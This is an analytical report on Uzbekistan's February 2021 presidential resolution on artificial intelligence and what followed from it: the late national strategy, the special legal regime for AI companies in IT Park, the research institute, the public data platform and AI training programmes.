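# Uzbekistan's 2021 presidential resolution on artificial intelligence and the special regime that followed

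## What the February 2021 resolution ordered and who had to carry it out

On 17 February 2021 Shavkat Mirziyoyev, the president of Uzbekistan, signed Resolution PP-4996, on creating conditions for the accelerated introduction of artificial intelligence (AI). It was the country's first legal act on AI. The resolution launched a programme for 2021 and 2022 with pilot projects in nine fields, a state research institute, a platform of public data for developers and new university places. It also called for a national AI strategy by the end of 2021. The OECD's *Resolution About Measures for Creation of Conditions for the Accelerated Implementation* (2025), an entry in a database of national AI policies, lists the resolution as binding and, as of December 2025, still active.

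Point 10 of the February resolution only told a group of state bodies to propose how a special regime might work. The regime is a legal status that lets approved AI companies and research bodies test products outside some ordinary legal limits. Mirziyoyev introduced the regime itself in a second act on 26 August 2021, according to IT Park's *Special mode in the field of artificial intelligence*, and the Cabinet of Ministers approved the rules for joining it on 29 November 2021, as Resolution No. 717.

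A presidential resolution (*postanovlenie* in Russian, *qaror* in Uzbek, hence the alternative number PQ-4996) is an order, addressed mainly to officials, that the president issues without a vote in parliament. The text on the website of the President of Uzbekistan (2021) lists tasks, naming a ministry for most of them, a date for many, and often the responsible official's surname in brackets. The resolution did not itself change other legislation, but it gave two ministries two months to send the Cabinet any amendments the programme would need.

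The programme built on "Digital Uzbekistan – 2030", the national strategy for digital infrastructure, online public services and the digital economy, which Mirziyoyev approved by decree on 5 October 2020. In the foreword to UNDP's *O‘zbekistonning raqamli iqtisodiyoti* (2025), the Ministry of Economy and Finance credits the strategy with spurring heavy investment in digital infrastructure and online public services. The same decree set up a Coordination Commission under the prime minister to run the strategy. In February 2021 the commission also took charge of AI. The pilots could also draw on IT Park, the state technology park for software firms, which gives its registered companies ("residents") tax and other benefits. IT Park had more than 2,000 residents by August 2024, according to the President of Uzbekistan (2024).

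Officials had made an earlier attempt in July 2020, when they released a draft presidential decree on an AI strategy for 2021–2022 for public comment. According to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan to adopt an artificial intelligence development strategy* (2020), the draft was largely about public education. It proposed an online database in Uzbek with basic concepts, news and short free courses, and a plan for science and engineering education up to 2030. It also proposed a national AI research centre under the Ministry of Innovative Development, which Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan to adopt Artificial Intelligence development strategy* also mentions. The February 2021 resolution kept the two-year span but applied it to a programme of measures, with the strategy itself still to be written. The research body was now under the Ministry for Development of Information Technologies and Communications (the ICT ministry).

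### The orders and their deadlines

The February resolution has twenty points and six annexes. Its main orders were these:

| Order | Responsible body | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Road maps for each body's own tasks | Bodies listed in three of the annexes, in agreement with the ICT ministry | 20 days |
| Timetable for adopting international AI and big-data standards | ICT ministry, Ministry of Innovative Development, the standards agency Uzstandart | One month |
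| Joint road map with Sber, a Russian banking and technology group | ICT ministry, Ministry of Innovative Development, two banks, an adviser to the prime minister | One month |
| Proposals for changes in legislation | ICT ministry, Ministry of Innovative Development | Two months |
| Proposals for a special legal regime | Working group of six state bodies | 1 June 2021 |
| Public data platform | ICT ministry, State Statistics Committee | 1 September 2021 |
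| AI degree places | Universities and research bodies listed in an annex | In stages from the 2021/2022 academic year |
| National AI strategy | Coordination Commission | 1 December 2021 |
| Pilot projects in nine fields | Ministries, agencies, banks and state companies in each field | 2021–2022 |
| Research institute | ICT ministry | State funding from 1 March 2021 |
| AI department with 15 posts | ICT ministry | None given |
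| Joint Alliance for AI development | ICT ministry as working body | None given |

The working group on the special regime brought together the ministries for the economy, ICT, innovation and justice, the Antimonopoly Committee and the Central Bank. Its proposals had to include help with financing for firms that moved their business to AI, subsidies for retraining staff so that they kept their jobs, and incentives for firms' own research. The list did not mention exemptions from the law, so point 10 left open which rules a company might not have to follow while testing a product.

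The twenty points also do not specify a sum of money. Research funds were to pass through a separate account in an existing innovation fund, and targeted funding required an opinion from the Coordination Commission's working body. The national strategy that Mirziyoyev approved in 2024 came with a five-year, interest-free loan of 50 million dollars.

### The chain of command

The resolution assigned most of the work to two ministries. The ICT ministry, under Sh. Sadikov, had to create the technical conditions for AI software and introduce the software. The Ministry of Innovative Development, under I. Abdurakhmonov, had to support research. Both ministers were personally responsible for carrying out the resolution, though none of its twenty points sets a penalty for failure. Above them, the Coordination Commission had to supervise the agencies involved and discuss progress every quarter.

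The weakness in this arrangement was that Prime Minister A. Aripov was largely responsible for holding his own Commission to its deadline. He chaired the Commission, which had to submit a strategy to the president by December. He and two presidential advisers also had to oversee the execution of the whole resolution.

The resolution gave the ICT ministry a new department for the introduction and development of AI, with 15 posts in the ministry's central office. It took these posts from two research centres, one at the Tashkent University of Information Technologies and one at the National University of Uzbekistan, and merged the centres into the new research institute. The adviser to the prime minister who ran the Cabinet's own IT department was to find the staff and coordinate their work, which limited the minister's control over them.

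The Joint Alliance was meant to keep agencies from paying separately for the same thing. Its members were to carry out priority AI projects jointly, keep development costs down and share what worked. The two lead ministries had proposed it with state bodies, commercial banks and large industrial enterprises. The ICT ministry served as its working body, in practice its secretariat. Kun.uz headlined its report on the resolution *Artificial Intelligence Development Alliance to appear in Uzbekistan*.

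### A strategy almost three years late

The AI strategy was due on 1 December 2021, and the Commission was to bring in leading foreign specialists and companies to help write it. According to *Sun’iy intellekt sohasidagi qonunchilik hujjatlari va strategik hujjatlar sharhi* (Abduraxmanov, Turdiqulova and colleagues, 2021), the strategy would contain a state programme of research projects, a one-year road map and indicators for each year. An information centre under the Ministry of Innovative Development published this digest on 21 October 2021, and its first author appears to be the minister himself. The digest lists aims but does not report how far the drafting had got, about six weeks before the deadline.

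The deadline passed, and the next firm date is 13 August 2024, when Mirziyoyev attended a presentation on AI and start-ups. According to the President of Uzbekistan's account, he ordered a strategy, a two-year programme of projects and an AI centre. The 2021 order does not appear in that account. A decree of 30 August, which followed a public dialogue between the president and entrepreneurs, formally established the basis for the work. Mirziyoyev approved the result on 14 October 2024, two years and ten months after the original deadline.

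It is unclear why the strategy took so long. The President of Uzbekistan's *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains a chapter on what followed from the February resolution, but the chapter does not mention the missed deadline. No published draft from between 2020 and 2024 has surfaced either. Government turnover may have contributed, since by May 2023 both responsible ministers had left the posts they held in 2021. The president signed the final text about two months after ordering it, so the writing was probably not the obstacle. More likely, nobody senior was pressing for it, but that is a guess.

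The 2024 strategy is more specific than the February 2021 resolution. It defines AI, which the resolution's twenty points did not, as a set of technological solutions that imitate human knowledge and skills and match the results of human intellectual work on specific tasks. It also sets targets for sales of AI-based software and services, which are to grow from 10 million dollars to 200 million in 2026 and 1.5 billion in 2030. A tenth of the services on the state's online portal are to run on AI by 2030. An action plan for 2024–2026 lists 21 tasks with dates and responsible bodies.

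Part of that plan consists of work that should already have been done under the 2021 programme. The programme's priorities included a legal framework with uniform requirements for AI and rules on liability, safety and transparency. Apart from the special regime, this framework had apparently not been created. The first point at the August 2024 meeting was that the country needed to create a legislative basis for AI, and the action plan begins with an inventory of existing legislation, due in April 2025. Draft rules on AI ethics were to reach the Cabinet in January 2026.

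The record on technical standards is more mixed. In 2021 the two lead ministries and Uzstandart had a month to agree on a timetable for turning international standards on AI and big data into Uzbek state standards. The 2024 action plan includes the task of harmonising nine national AI standards with international ones during 2025 and 2026, and lists the drafting of new standards as a separate task. Nine national standards must therefore have existed by then, as a result of the 2021 order or a later one. A standard copied from an international text should hardly need harmonising with it three years later, so either the Uzbek standards differed from the international texts or those texts had since changed. The plan does not give the standards' titles, so one cannot tell which.

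### What became of the ministry, the department and the Alliance

The ICT ministry became the Ministry of Digital Technologies soon after the programme ended, between August 2022 and May 2023. In an August 2022 resolution on the ICT sector, Mirziyoyev still addressed Sh. Shermatov as minister under the old name. The President of Uzbekistan's *Ma’muriy islohotlar doirasida raqamli texnologiyalar sohasida davlat boshqaruvini samarali tashkil etish chora-tadbirlari*, a decree of 24 May 2023, sets out the structure of the new ministry, which Shermatov headed by that spring. It carried out a decree of 25 January 2023 on the organisation of the executive bodies, which suggests the change was part of that winter's general government reshuffle.

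The decree of May 2023 neither amended nor repealed the February resolution. AI adoption policy became one of the new ministry's priorities, and the ministry became the working body of the Coordination Commission. Aripov still headed the 25-member Commission, with Shermatov as his deputy. Responsibility for AI thus stayed with much the same institution under a new name. Abdurakhmonov, the other minister whom the February resolution had made personally responsible, also sat on the Commission, by then as minister of higher education, science and innovation.

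There is less evidence about the AI department. The organisation chart in the decree shows the bodies subordinate to the ministry, including the research institute, but omits the ministry's internal departments, so it does not establish whether the AI department existed in 2023. The list of results in the 2024 strategy covers the institute, the data platform, the university courses and the pilots, but not the department.

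The President of Uzbekistan's 2024 resolution turned the ministry's Center for Digital Economy Research into a Center for the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Digital Economy. Its powers are broader than those described for the 2021 department. State bodies and state-owned companies must open their information systems and databases to the centre on request, except for legally protected data, and the centre gives an expert evaluation of software and information systems that use AI. It may also earn money, for instance by selling stakes in start-ups that it has supplied with technical infrastructure, and is eventually meant to fund itself. This could create a conflict of interest if the centre ever has to assess a firm in which it holds shares. In October 2025 the President of Uzbekistan's *Issues of developing infrastructure and personnel potential* (2025) confirmed that the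 centre existed.

The Joint Alliance is also missing from the 2024 list of results. On 21 October 2025, Mirziyoyev announced an "Artificial Intelligence Alliance" of companies, banks, universities and state enterprises. Fergana's *President of Uzbekistan Announces Creation of “Artificial Intelligence Alliance”* describes it as a body still to be established, which suggests that the first alliance was not working. The 2021 Alliance was meant to build things jointly and save money, while the new one was meant to foster international cooperation, publicise Uzbek AI projects and help local specialists attend exhibitions and conferences abroad. By 1 August 2026 it had 40 member organisations, according to the Government of Uzbekistan's *The Artificial Intelligence Alliance Summarizes the Results of Its Activities* (2026). The shares it gives work out to 18 private-sector members, 14 universities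 and research institutions, and 8 state organisations.

### The readiness index

The 2021 programme aimed, among other things, to raise Uzbekistan's place in prestigious international rankings. Officials most often cite the Government AI Readiness Index, which the British consultancy Oxford Insights has published since 2017. It estimates how well prepared governments are to use AI in public services, using 39 indicators in three blocks: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure.

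In the 2023 edition Uzbekistan ranked 87th, eight places lower than the year before. It scored 43.79 out of 100, just below the world average of 44.94 and above the median of 41.37, according to a Government of Uzbekistan brochure on the national strategy. In the next edition it rose 17 places to 70th of 188 countries, first in Central Asia. The President of Uzbekistan presented this in October 2025 as the result of consistent reforms.

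Neither movement measures the effect of the February resolution. A rank depends on what every other country does, and Uzbekistan fell eight places while the resolution was fully in force. The total score is the average of three blocks, and in 2023 Kazakhstan, 15 places higher, led Uzbekistan by 4.77 points. In the government block, where a presidential order should show up first, Uzbekistan was slightly ahead of Kazakhstan, with 49.07 against 48.56. The whole gap came from data and infrastructure (57.49 against 66.13) and from the technology sector (24.80 against 30.97), where the maturity of a country's firms depends on much more than one resolution.

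The timing of the later rise does not match any single act either. The 2024 strategy set targets of 75th place for 2026, 65th for 2028 and 50th for 2030. Uzbekistan had already passed the 2026 target when the president's office announced 70th place in October 2025. The ministry was not due to finish buying the computing cluster, which much of the strategy depends on, until half a year later.

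## How the special regime for AI companies works

The special regime took a little over nine months to set up, which was quick by the standards of the 2021 programme. The working group under point 10 had until 1 June 2021 to make proposals based on the best foreign practice. Mirziyoyev signed the August resolution twelve weeks after that deadline, and the Cabinet approved Regulation No. 717 three months later.

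The regime differed from what the President of Uzbekistan had asked for in point 10. The financing, retraining and research support listed there would suit a bank or a textile mill that wanted to adopt the technology. The August resolution, as IT Park described it in December 2021, created a regime for IT Park residents, most of which sell software to others. Its benefits include training support, but for the AI company's own employees. The working group may also have proposed the financing programme or the research incentives, but neither became part of the regime.

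Point 10 introduced its list with the word "including", which left room for what became the regime's main benefit, permission to work outside some legal limits.

### From application to registration

For example, a start-up whose software uses bank customers' transactions to decide who gets a loan must first become a resident of IT Park. Resolution No. 589 (Cabinet of Ministers of Uzbekistan, 2019) sets out how a company gains and loses that status. The start-up then submits its project through a web portal.

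UzDaily's *Uzbekistan to set a special regime in the field of artificial intelligence* describes the next steps. The ICT ministry has five working days to carry out a preliminary technical examination. The Expert Council (a panel under the ministry) and the Coordination Commission then each give an opinion on the project. Based on these opinions, the ministry registers the start-up as a participant or rejects it.

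The five days cover only the first step, and neither IT Park nor UzDaily mentions a deadline for the two opinions or the final decision. The Commission looks like the slowest part of the procedure, since it was required to discuss the AI programme only once a quarter. If it considered applications only at those meetings, a small company could wait three months for an opinion on one piece of software.

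IT Park lists three grounds for refusal:

- the applicant owes taxes or other obligatory payments;
- the applicant is in bankruptcy or liquidation;
- the Expert Council finds the project "morally obsolete, unpromising or insignificant".

"Morally obsolete" is a literal translation of a Russian expression for equipment or technology that still works but has been superseded by newer products. An official can check the first two grounds against a register, but the third depends on the Council's judgement. Neither account mentions criteria for the third ground or a way to appeal.

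None of the three grounds for refusal that IT Park lists concerns danger to the public, so under them the ministry could not refuse a solvent firm with a new and promising product because the test might hurt someone. The applicant also does not have to show that an existing rule hinders it, although that is the usual reason for wanting an exemption.

### What a participant gains

A participant keeps the ordinary benefits of an IT Park resident and receives several more.

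The most far-reaching is the right to carry out activities experimentally outside "established legal restrictions". IT Park lists currency, tax and banking restrictions, followed by "etc.", so others may qualify. The start-up with the loan software might be able to test it on real borrowers without meeting every requirement that binds a bank. But it is unclear who decides which rule to lift, for whom and for how long. The ICT ministry handles admission, while the Central Bank supervises banks and the tax authorities collect tax. The Central Bank belonged to the working group under point 10, but it has no say over individual applicants in either account. A cautious company would probably want the Central Bank's written consent before relying on a certificate from another body.

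The two accounts contradict each other on training. According to UzDaily, participants compensate the state for the cost of training and retraining their employees. According to IT Park, participants get back what they spend on training, under a procedure from a presidential resolution of 13 October 2020 (PP-4862). IT Park's version is much more likely to be right because it names the payment procedure, it matches the subsidies in point 10, and a charge would be odd in a list of benefits. UzDaily's English text probably reverses the direction of the payment because of a translation error.

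Participants also pay half the usual fee for permits. The saving depends on which permits a project needs, and most software may need none.

The last benefit is that participants may obtain the documents they need for a pilot project from ministries, agencies and other organisations, except for state secrets and other legally protected material. They may also receive personal data in depersonalised form, with the details that identify people removed. For an AI developer this could be more useful than the legal exemptions, because a system that learns from records needs a great many of them. The public data platform, which the February resolution also ordered, offers data that agencies have chosen to publish, but participants can also request unpublished data. Neither account gives agencies a deadline for answering, or explains how a participant must store the data and when it must delete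 them. Those rules matter because someone who combines several sets of records can sometimes work out whose they are, even after names have been removed.

### A status within IT Park

The regime is a legal status, although UzDaily's description of it as "a separate link of the IT-park" could suggest a physical zone. IT Park refers to applying for "the status of a participant", and neither account mentions a site, a boundary or a duty to move. A participant is therefore a resident with extra rights, and a company that lost its residency would presumably lose those rights too.

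The eligibility of research bodies is less clear. UzDaily writes that both legal entities and scientific organisations test software under the regime, while IT Park describes the regime as open to IT Park residents. A state institute may have to register with IT Park, a technology park for software firms, before it can apply.

### How it compares with a regulatory sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, firms test new products under relaxed rules while a regulator supervises them. UNDP's *AI Sandboxes in Uzbekistan* (2025), a guide for Uzbek officials published in February 2026, quotes an OECD definition in which firms try out innovations with real users and the regulator keeps oversight and protects consumers. The special regime clearly meets the first part of this definition, on trying out innovations with real users.

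The accounts by IT Park and UzDaily do not mention a time limit on tests, a supervisor to follow them, a rule on who pays for harm, any protection for the people on whom companies test their products, or a procedure for ending a test. Regulation No. 717 may still cover some of these. IT Park was advertising the regime to its residents and had little reason to dwell on duties, although applicants would need to know about a time limit.

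Without an exit procedure, it is unclear what happens to a successful product. If the loan software worked well, the company would have customers and a business that is lawful only because of its special status. It would then need either a permanent exemption, which would give it an advantage over competitors, or a route to an ordinary licence. Kazakhstan addressed this problem in the financial sandbox it opened in Astana in January 2018. According to UNDP, firms there work under lighter rules until they obtain full authorisation or close down.

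Uzbekistan's own later rules are also more complete. On 9 November 2022, Mirziyoyev signed a decree on simpler business regulation that introduced a general regulatory sandbox from 1 January 2023, according to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan introduces a special legal regime "Regulatory Sandbox"*. The Tashkent Times described it as testing in "a controlled limited environment". The Cabinet approved the procedure on 23 November 2023, as Resolution No. 617. It covers e-commerce, transport and logistics, agriculture, industry, and construction. An applicant must submit a budget with its sources of funding, measures to protect customers, and the figures it will use to judge the test. Officials have 30 days to review the application, and a project may run for up to three years.

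Some of the people UNDP consulted found the 2023 sandbox too broad, slow, vague about who is responsible for what, and poorly suited to AI. They wanted a sandbox that would deal with access to data, accountability for algorithms and the evaluation of models. The 2021 regime had made some provision for access to data, which these critics found missing from the 2023 sandbox. The guide takes this criticism from a companion study by the firm StratejAI, UNDP's *Adoption of AI in the Private Sector in Uzbekistan* (2026).

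### Participants

No participant in the special regime is publicly known, and neither is the total number. There is also no known case of officials exempting an AI company from a particular rule. Companies may have joined without publicity, but because the scheme was meant to attract applicants, officials would probably have publicized a success within five years.

The available figures count AI companies resident in IT Park, not participants in the special regime. The President of Uzbekistan's 2024 strategy put the number at 10. In August 2026 the president's office expected 300 that year, according to the President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026). Nothing indicates how many of these companies ever applied for the regime. If only residents working on AI could join, it is unlikely to have had more than about ten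 participants in 2024.

By comparison, the National Agency for Perspective Projects registered the first participant in its crypto-asset sandbox on 28 April 2023, about four months after the launch. UzDaily named the company, United Integrator UZINFOCOM, and described its project to issue blockchain certificates for names in Uzbekistan's internet domain. An Uzbek agency could therefore launch a special regime, find a participant and make this public within months.

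Demand for the AI regime may have been low. An exemption is useful only if a rule gets in the way, and in 2021 Uzbekistan had no law on AI. Crypto firms, by contrast, needed the state's permission to trade. A company that made software for reading X-rays or forecasting harvests would have gained little from relief from currency rules, and as an IT Park resident it already had tax benefits. The regime would have been most useful to financial companies, and the Central Bank has since launched a sandbox for financial services that also covers AI products. This explanation fits the facts but is not based on evidence from the companies.

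### The regime's legal position in 2026

It is uncertain whether the special regime is still in force. No known act repeals the August resolution or Regulation No. 717, so the regime probably still exists on paper, but recent guides to the field leave it out. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists two Uzbek legal acts on AI, both from 2026. UNDP's table of sandbox initiatives in Uzbekistan has nine entries, including a completed road-design project and an initiative that officials had only announced, but it omits the 2021 AI regime.

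Law No. 1115, which Mirziyoyev signed on 21 January 2026, is the first of the two acts on Morrison Foerster's list. It amends the Law on Informatization and the Code of Administrative Liability. The Government of Uzbekistan's *Liability Established for the Illegal Processing of Personal Data Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the law sets general principles for using AI and clarifies the powers of the state body in charge. Its definition of AI is close to the one in the 2024 strategy but adds independent learning. Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan tightens oversight of AI with penalties for data misuse* (2026) reported that decisions that have legal consequences or affect a person's rights and freedoms may not be based on AI alone. The law also introduces a penalty for using AI to process or spread personal data unlawfully.

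The second act, in force since 17 June 2026, is a ministerial order that sets ethical rules for developing, introducing and using AI. Its principles include legality and putting the interests of individuals, society and the state first, according to Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan introduces ethical guidelines for AI use* (2026). Organisations and specialists who work with AI must comply with the rules, and Morrison Foerster describes the duties on developers, implementers and users as binding.

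These acts could make an AI sandbox more useful than it was in 2021. Refusing someone credit may well count as a decision that affects their rights, in which case a bank using the loan software from the earlier example would now have to involve a human or obtain an exemption. The special regime probably cannot provide that exemption, because a Cabinet resolution ranks below a law. The restrictions that IT Park named in 2021 also concerned money and taxes, not the rights of the people a system makes decisions about.

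### Newer regimes for technology companies

Since 2023 the government has added other special arrangements that an AI company might prefer.

| Arrangement | Start | Intended users | Main relief | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special regime for AI | 2021 | IT Park residents working on AI | Tests outside some legal limits, agency data, training costs, cheaper permits | None mentioned by IT Park or UzDaily |
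| General sandbox | 2023 | Firms in five sectors | Temporarily relaxed rules | Up to three years per project |
| Enterprise Uzbekistan | 2024 | Mainly foreign digital companies | Separate rules on tax, customs, labour, data and disputes | Five years |
| Karakalpakstan incentives | 2025 | Investors in large AI and data projects | Tax and customs exemptions, cheap electricity | Some tax exemptions until 2040 |

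Mirziyoyev founded Enterprise Uzbekistan, an international centre for digital technologies, by decree in February 2024. IT Park's directorate is the only shareholder of the company that runs it, according to the Government of Uzbekistan's *Uzbekistan Establishes Special International Legal Regime at “Enterprise Uzbekistan” Digital Center*. Unlike the 2021 regime, the centre has a territory. Yuz.uz, an Uzbek news site, reported that its legal regime draws on the common law of England and Wales, and that companies there may create and develop AI. UNDP lists the centre's sandbox as in operation, under a council that the prime minister leads. The centre appeals to foreign companies because they can work under legal principles their lawyers already know, whereas the 2021 regime offered exceptions to Uzbek rules that those lawyers would first have to learn.

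The Karakalpakstan incentives subsidise data centres and have no testing element. Under a decree of 22 October 2025, foreign companies that build AI or data infrastructure worth more than 100 million dollars in this north-western republic pay no customs duty or value-added tax on imported servers, graphics processors and cooling systems that are not made in Uzbekistan. UzA's *Uzbekistan offers tax-free regime for $100 mln AI and data projects* sets out these terms. IT Park residents, including exporters of cloud and AI services, are also exempt from profit, property and land taxes until 2040, according to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Introduces Tax Incentives for AI and Data Center Projects*. The President of Uzbekistan's *The implementation of artificial intelligence technologies to be elevated* (2025) also reports an electricity tariff of 5 cents. A start-up with a new diagnostic program but little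 money would not benefit from the equipment exemptions.

### The outside assessment

In its 2026 guide, UNDP concludes that Uzbekistan "appears to be in the scoping stage" of AI regulatory sandboxes. Sophie Tomlinson of the Datasphere Initiative, a research organisation that worked on the guide, also recalled that the sandbox initiative was "still in early stages" when she visited. If both descriptions are right, the admission rules for AI companies that Uzbekistan approved in 2021 had led to almost nothing.

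The guide is weaker evidence than it may seem. It draws on interviews with 14 experts from the public and private sectors, held between August and October 2025, and five replies to a survey. Its writers did not get to discuss AI sandboxes with officials of the Ministry of Digital Technologies, the successor to the ministry that had run admissions, so they may have missed the regime. But the survey asked directly whether Uzbekistan had ever run a sandbox in any sector, and three of the five respondents knew of a concrete one. The guide still does not mention the 2021 regime.

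Some of the guide's advice concerns matters that the regime had already begun to address. UNDP tells officials to find out first whether they have a legal mandate for a sandbox, and refers them to the general procedure of 2023. It proposes giving small companies access to anonymised data. The people it surveyed suggested that the Ministry of Digital Technologies coordinate the work, together with the data protection authority, the Ministry of Justice, the regulators of each sector, universities and civil society. They also wanted private companies to help write the rules from the start, and proposed judging a sandbox by, among other things, how long a test takes to change policy.

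## The research institute, public data and training of specialists

The February resolution was meant to supply the data and staff that companies need to build their products. A company that lacks either can make little use of permission to test a product.

### A merger of two university centres

The Research Institute for the Development of Digital Technologies and Artificial Intelligence was formed from the Scientific and Innovation Centre of Information and Communication Technologies, at the Tashkent University of Information Technologies, and the Scientific and Practical Centre for Intellectual Software Systems, at the National University. As the legal successor to both centres, the institute took over their contracts and obligations.

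The President of Uzbekistan gave the institute four tasks:

- to organise research that would help carry out "Digital Uzbekistan – 2030" and bring AI into the economy, social services and government;
- to do basic and applied research on AI;
- to develop AI products that automate management and production, including the models, algorithms and software behind them;
- to work with leading research institutions abroad.

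From 1 March 2021 the state budget paid for the institute's running costs, its buildings and the wages of all staff except researchers. The resolution does not specify who would pay the researchers, who were probably paid from project grants. Salaries followed the Academy of Sciences scales, which is unlikely to have helped the institute compete with software companies for programmers. The ICT ministry had to cover the 2021 costs from its existing budget, and the institute became a regular item in the state budget only in 2022.

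The institute opened in Tashkent that summer, according to Yuz.uz's report of 3 August, *Research Institute for the Development of Digital Technologies and Artificial Intelligence established* (2021). Its joint laboratory with the National University occupied rooms in the university's building rent-free. Staff who came from the university in the merger may therefore have changed employers while working in much the same place.

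### What the institute has produced

The institute appears under several names. ICT Week's *Digital Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry in a trade fair's exhibitor list, gives its fields as machine learning, image recognition, language processing and "smart systems". The page *Science and Research* on the government's AI portal describes an "Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of Uzbekistan (AIRI)", which is probably the same body and is unrelated to the Moscow institute with the same acronym. The portal also lists robotics and machine translation. Its counters for laboratories, employees, doctors of science and PhD students all show zero, which must be a fault or an unfinished page, since people at the institute publish research. Neither page names a director.

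Some of that research comes from the institute's Laboratory of Biometric Systems, where Shavkat Fazilov and Olimjon Mirzaev work on face recognition. Opanasenko, Fazilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Ensemble Approach To Face Recognition In Access Control Systems*, combined several simple algorithms into one. Each algorithm scores how closely a new picture resembles the pictures of each known person. The method sorts the algorithms into groups that behave alike and keeps one from each group, so that they do not all make the same mistakes. It then adds up the scores:

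B(K, F) = g₁B₁(K, F) + g₂B₂(K, F) + …

Here B₁(K, F) is the first algorithm's score for how closely face F resembles person K, and g₁ is that algorithm's learned weight. The system accepts the match if the total is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the total is below a lower threshold, and makes no decision in between.

The researchers tested four algorithms, separately and in combination, on a standard set of 400 images of 40 people and on the laboratory's own set of 415 colour images of 34 people. The combination was more accurate than the best single algorithm. The result is sound but small. A bank or ministry has to tell apart far more than 74 people, and outperforming its component algorithms does not show how the combination would compare with the neural networks in commercial products.

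Two more papers from the same year are on closely related subjects. *Multilevel Face Recognition System* (Opanasenko, Fazilov and colleagues, 2024) describes a hierarchy of recognisers in which those at the bottom pass on "soft" decisions, or scores, instead of a plain yes or no. *Construction of a recognition algorithm based on the assessment of the interdependence* (Fazilov, Mirzaev and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of algorithms that use the relations between parts of a face. The topic was sensible, because the February resolution also ordered face identification for online public and financial services. But there is no sign that any of these services uses the institute's methods, or that the institute has put another product into use. Three papers by one group of authors are also a narrow basis for judging a whole institute.

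The President's 2024 strategy gave the institute mostly work other than research. Together with the Ministry of Digital Technologies and the new AI centre, it had to help launch a computing cluster and a big data server, set up AI training for officials and bank staff, and improve the country's place in international rankings. For the rankings, it was to bring in foreign experts by May 2025 and send proposals to the Cabinet by September. It also shares responsibility for yearly courses for state employees, with programmes due each August and teaching each October. In a small institute, these tasks could take up much of the researchers' time.

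The cluster, a supercomputer at the state's Digital Government data centre, started work in July 2026 and was 90 percent busy within a month, according to the President of Uzbekistan. It is unclear how much of this was the institute's work.

### Research grants

The separate account for AI research belonged to the Fund for the Support of Innovative Development and Novel Ideas. The Ministry of Innovative Development could also move money from the state's general science programmes into the fund for AI. Such a transfer needed an opinion from the Coordination Commission itself, while an ordinary grant needed one only from its working body.

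The arrangement may have become awkward in May 2023, when the Ministry of Digital Technologies became the working body. If the 2021 rule still applied, the ministry was giving opinions on grants that its own institute could apply for.

No total for the account has surfaced, nor a list of the projects it paid for. The nearest thing to a set of figures is on a department page, Tashkent University of Information Technologies' *Artificial Intelligence*, which lists four projects with budgets in soums:

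| Project | Type | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| New smart materials, big data and process modelling | Basic research | 4.3 billion soums |
| AI methods for biomedical signals and medical images | Basic research | 2.1 billion soums |
| Software for medical images and object recognition | Applied | 1.8 billion soums |
| Smart robot for an infectious diseases hospital | Applied | 1.5 billion soums |

The four add up to 9.7 billion soums, roughly 800,000 dollars. The page does not name the funder, so it is unclear whether the money came through the special account. Spread over several years, the sum is modest for the AI department of the country's main IT university. By comparison, the state had put computing equipment worth 24 million dollars into operation by August 2026.

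### The data platform

The public data platform, due by 1 September 2021, was meant for Uzbek research bodies, universities and software developers who needed data for AI systems. An annex listed the datasets that agencies had to publish there during 2021. The heads of those agencies were personally responsible for publishing complete, current and accurate data on time. A state inspectorate for information technology and telecommunications had to monitor access and quality.

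The platform appeared as part of the government's existing Open Data Portal, at the same address, data.egov.uz. It is unclear whether the ministry met the September deadline, but the platform existed by 28 July 2022, when the State Committee of the Republic of Uzbekistan on Statistics reported on a webinar where officials and foreign experts discussed how to develop it further.

According to the 2024 strategy, the portal had 5,777 statistical and sectoral datasets but only 16 interagency datasets in open format for AI projects, its main purpose. Either the 2021 list was short or the agencies had not finished working through it three years later. The strategy sets targets of 50 AI datasets in 2026, 100 in 2028 and 200 in 2030.

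These targets are easy to meet without providing useful data, because a table with a dozen rows and an archive of 20,000 scans each count as one dataset. A separate, more informative list in the same strategy names 25 kinds of "big data" that agencies must supply to the Ministry of Digital Technologies, and gives the type, volume and update frequency of most of them. They include recordings of human speech, images of sign language, photographs of cracks in buildings, soil data and samples from the national herbarium. The data must comply with the rules on personal data, with names removed if necessary.

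The medical entries are probably the most valuable to an AI developer. The Ministry of Health is responsible for seven of the 25 entries, including 20,000 images from CT, MRI and similar scans. But all seven are due "annually after the information system is established", so in October 2024 the ministry still lacked the system needed to supply them. The database for the whole collection was due on 1 September 2025, but the action plan schedules the launch of its server equipment for June 2026, nine months later.

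In August 2026 the president's office announced an inventory of the data held by ministries and agencies. Officials must make these data complete, reliable and compatible across systems, and develop good datasets for each sector. Agency heads were already personally responsible for the data's completeness and accuracy in 2021. An inventory normally comes before a publication programme, and ordering one five years later suggests that the government still did not know exactly what data it held.

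### Degrees, courses and doctoral places

The orders on training were more specific than those on research, and the government has reported results for two of them:

| Order in the February resolution | Reported result |
|---|---|
| AI degrees on state grants, in stages from 2021/2022 | 572 students admitted at 12 institutions, beginning in 2023/2024 |
| Courses on applying AI in the economy and government | Courses at 15 institutions from 2021/2022 |
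| At least one leading foreign expert at each listed institution from 2021/2022 | None published |
| Yearly quotas of five for doctoral students and five for trainee researchers | None published |
| A doctoral specialisation in digital technologies and AI | None published |

The Russian text of the quota is slightly ambiguous, but the most natural reading is five places in each category, or ten a year, which was very few for a national programme. If students filled every doctoral place and finished in three years, the quota would have produced about 15 PhDs by the end of 2026. The 2024 strategy's target is 20 teachers with higher degrees in AI at IT universities by then, and 40 by 2030.

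The promise of foreign experts was more ambitious but had less support, because universities had to pay them from their own income, outside the state budget. The order therefore cost the government nothing and was probably hardest for poorer universities to carry out.

Some universities soon set up AI departments. The rector of the Tashkent University of Information Technologies created one on 18 August 2021, citing the February resolution, about two weeks before the academic year began. It now has 16 teachers, including three full professors, and offers courses from machine learning to robotics. According to a staff page, the National University of Uzbekistan had a head of an AI department from 2022 and a joint department of software engineering and AI by April 2024.

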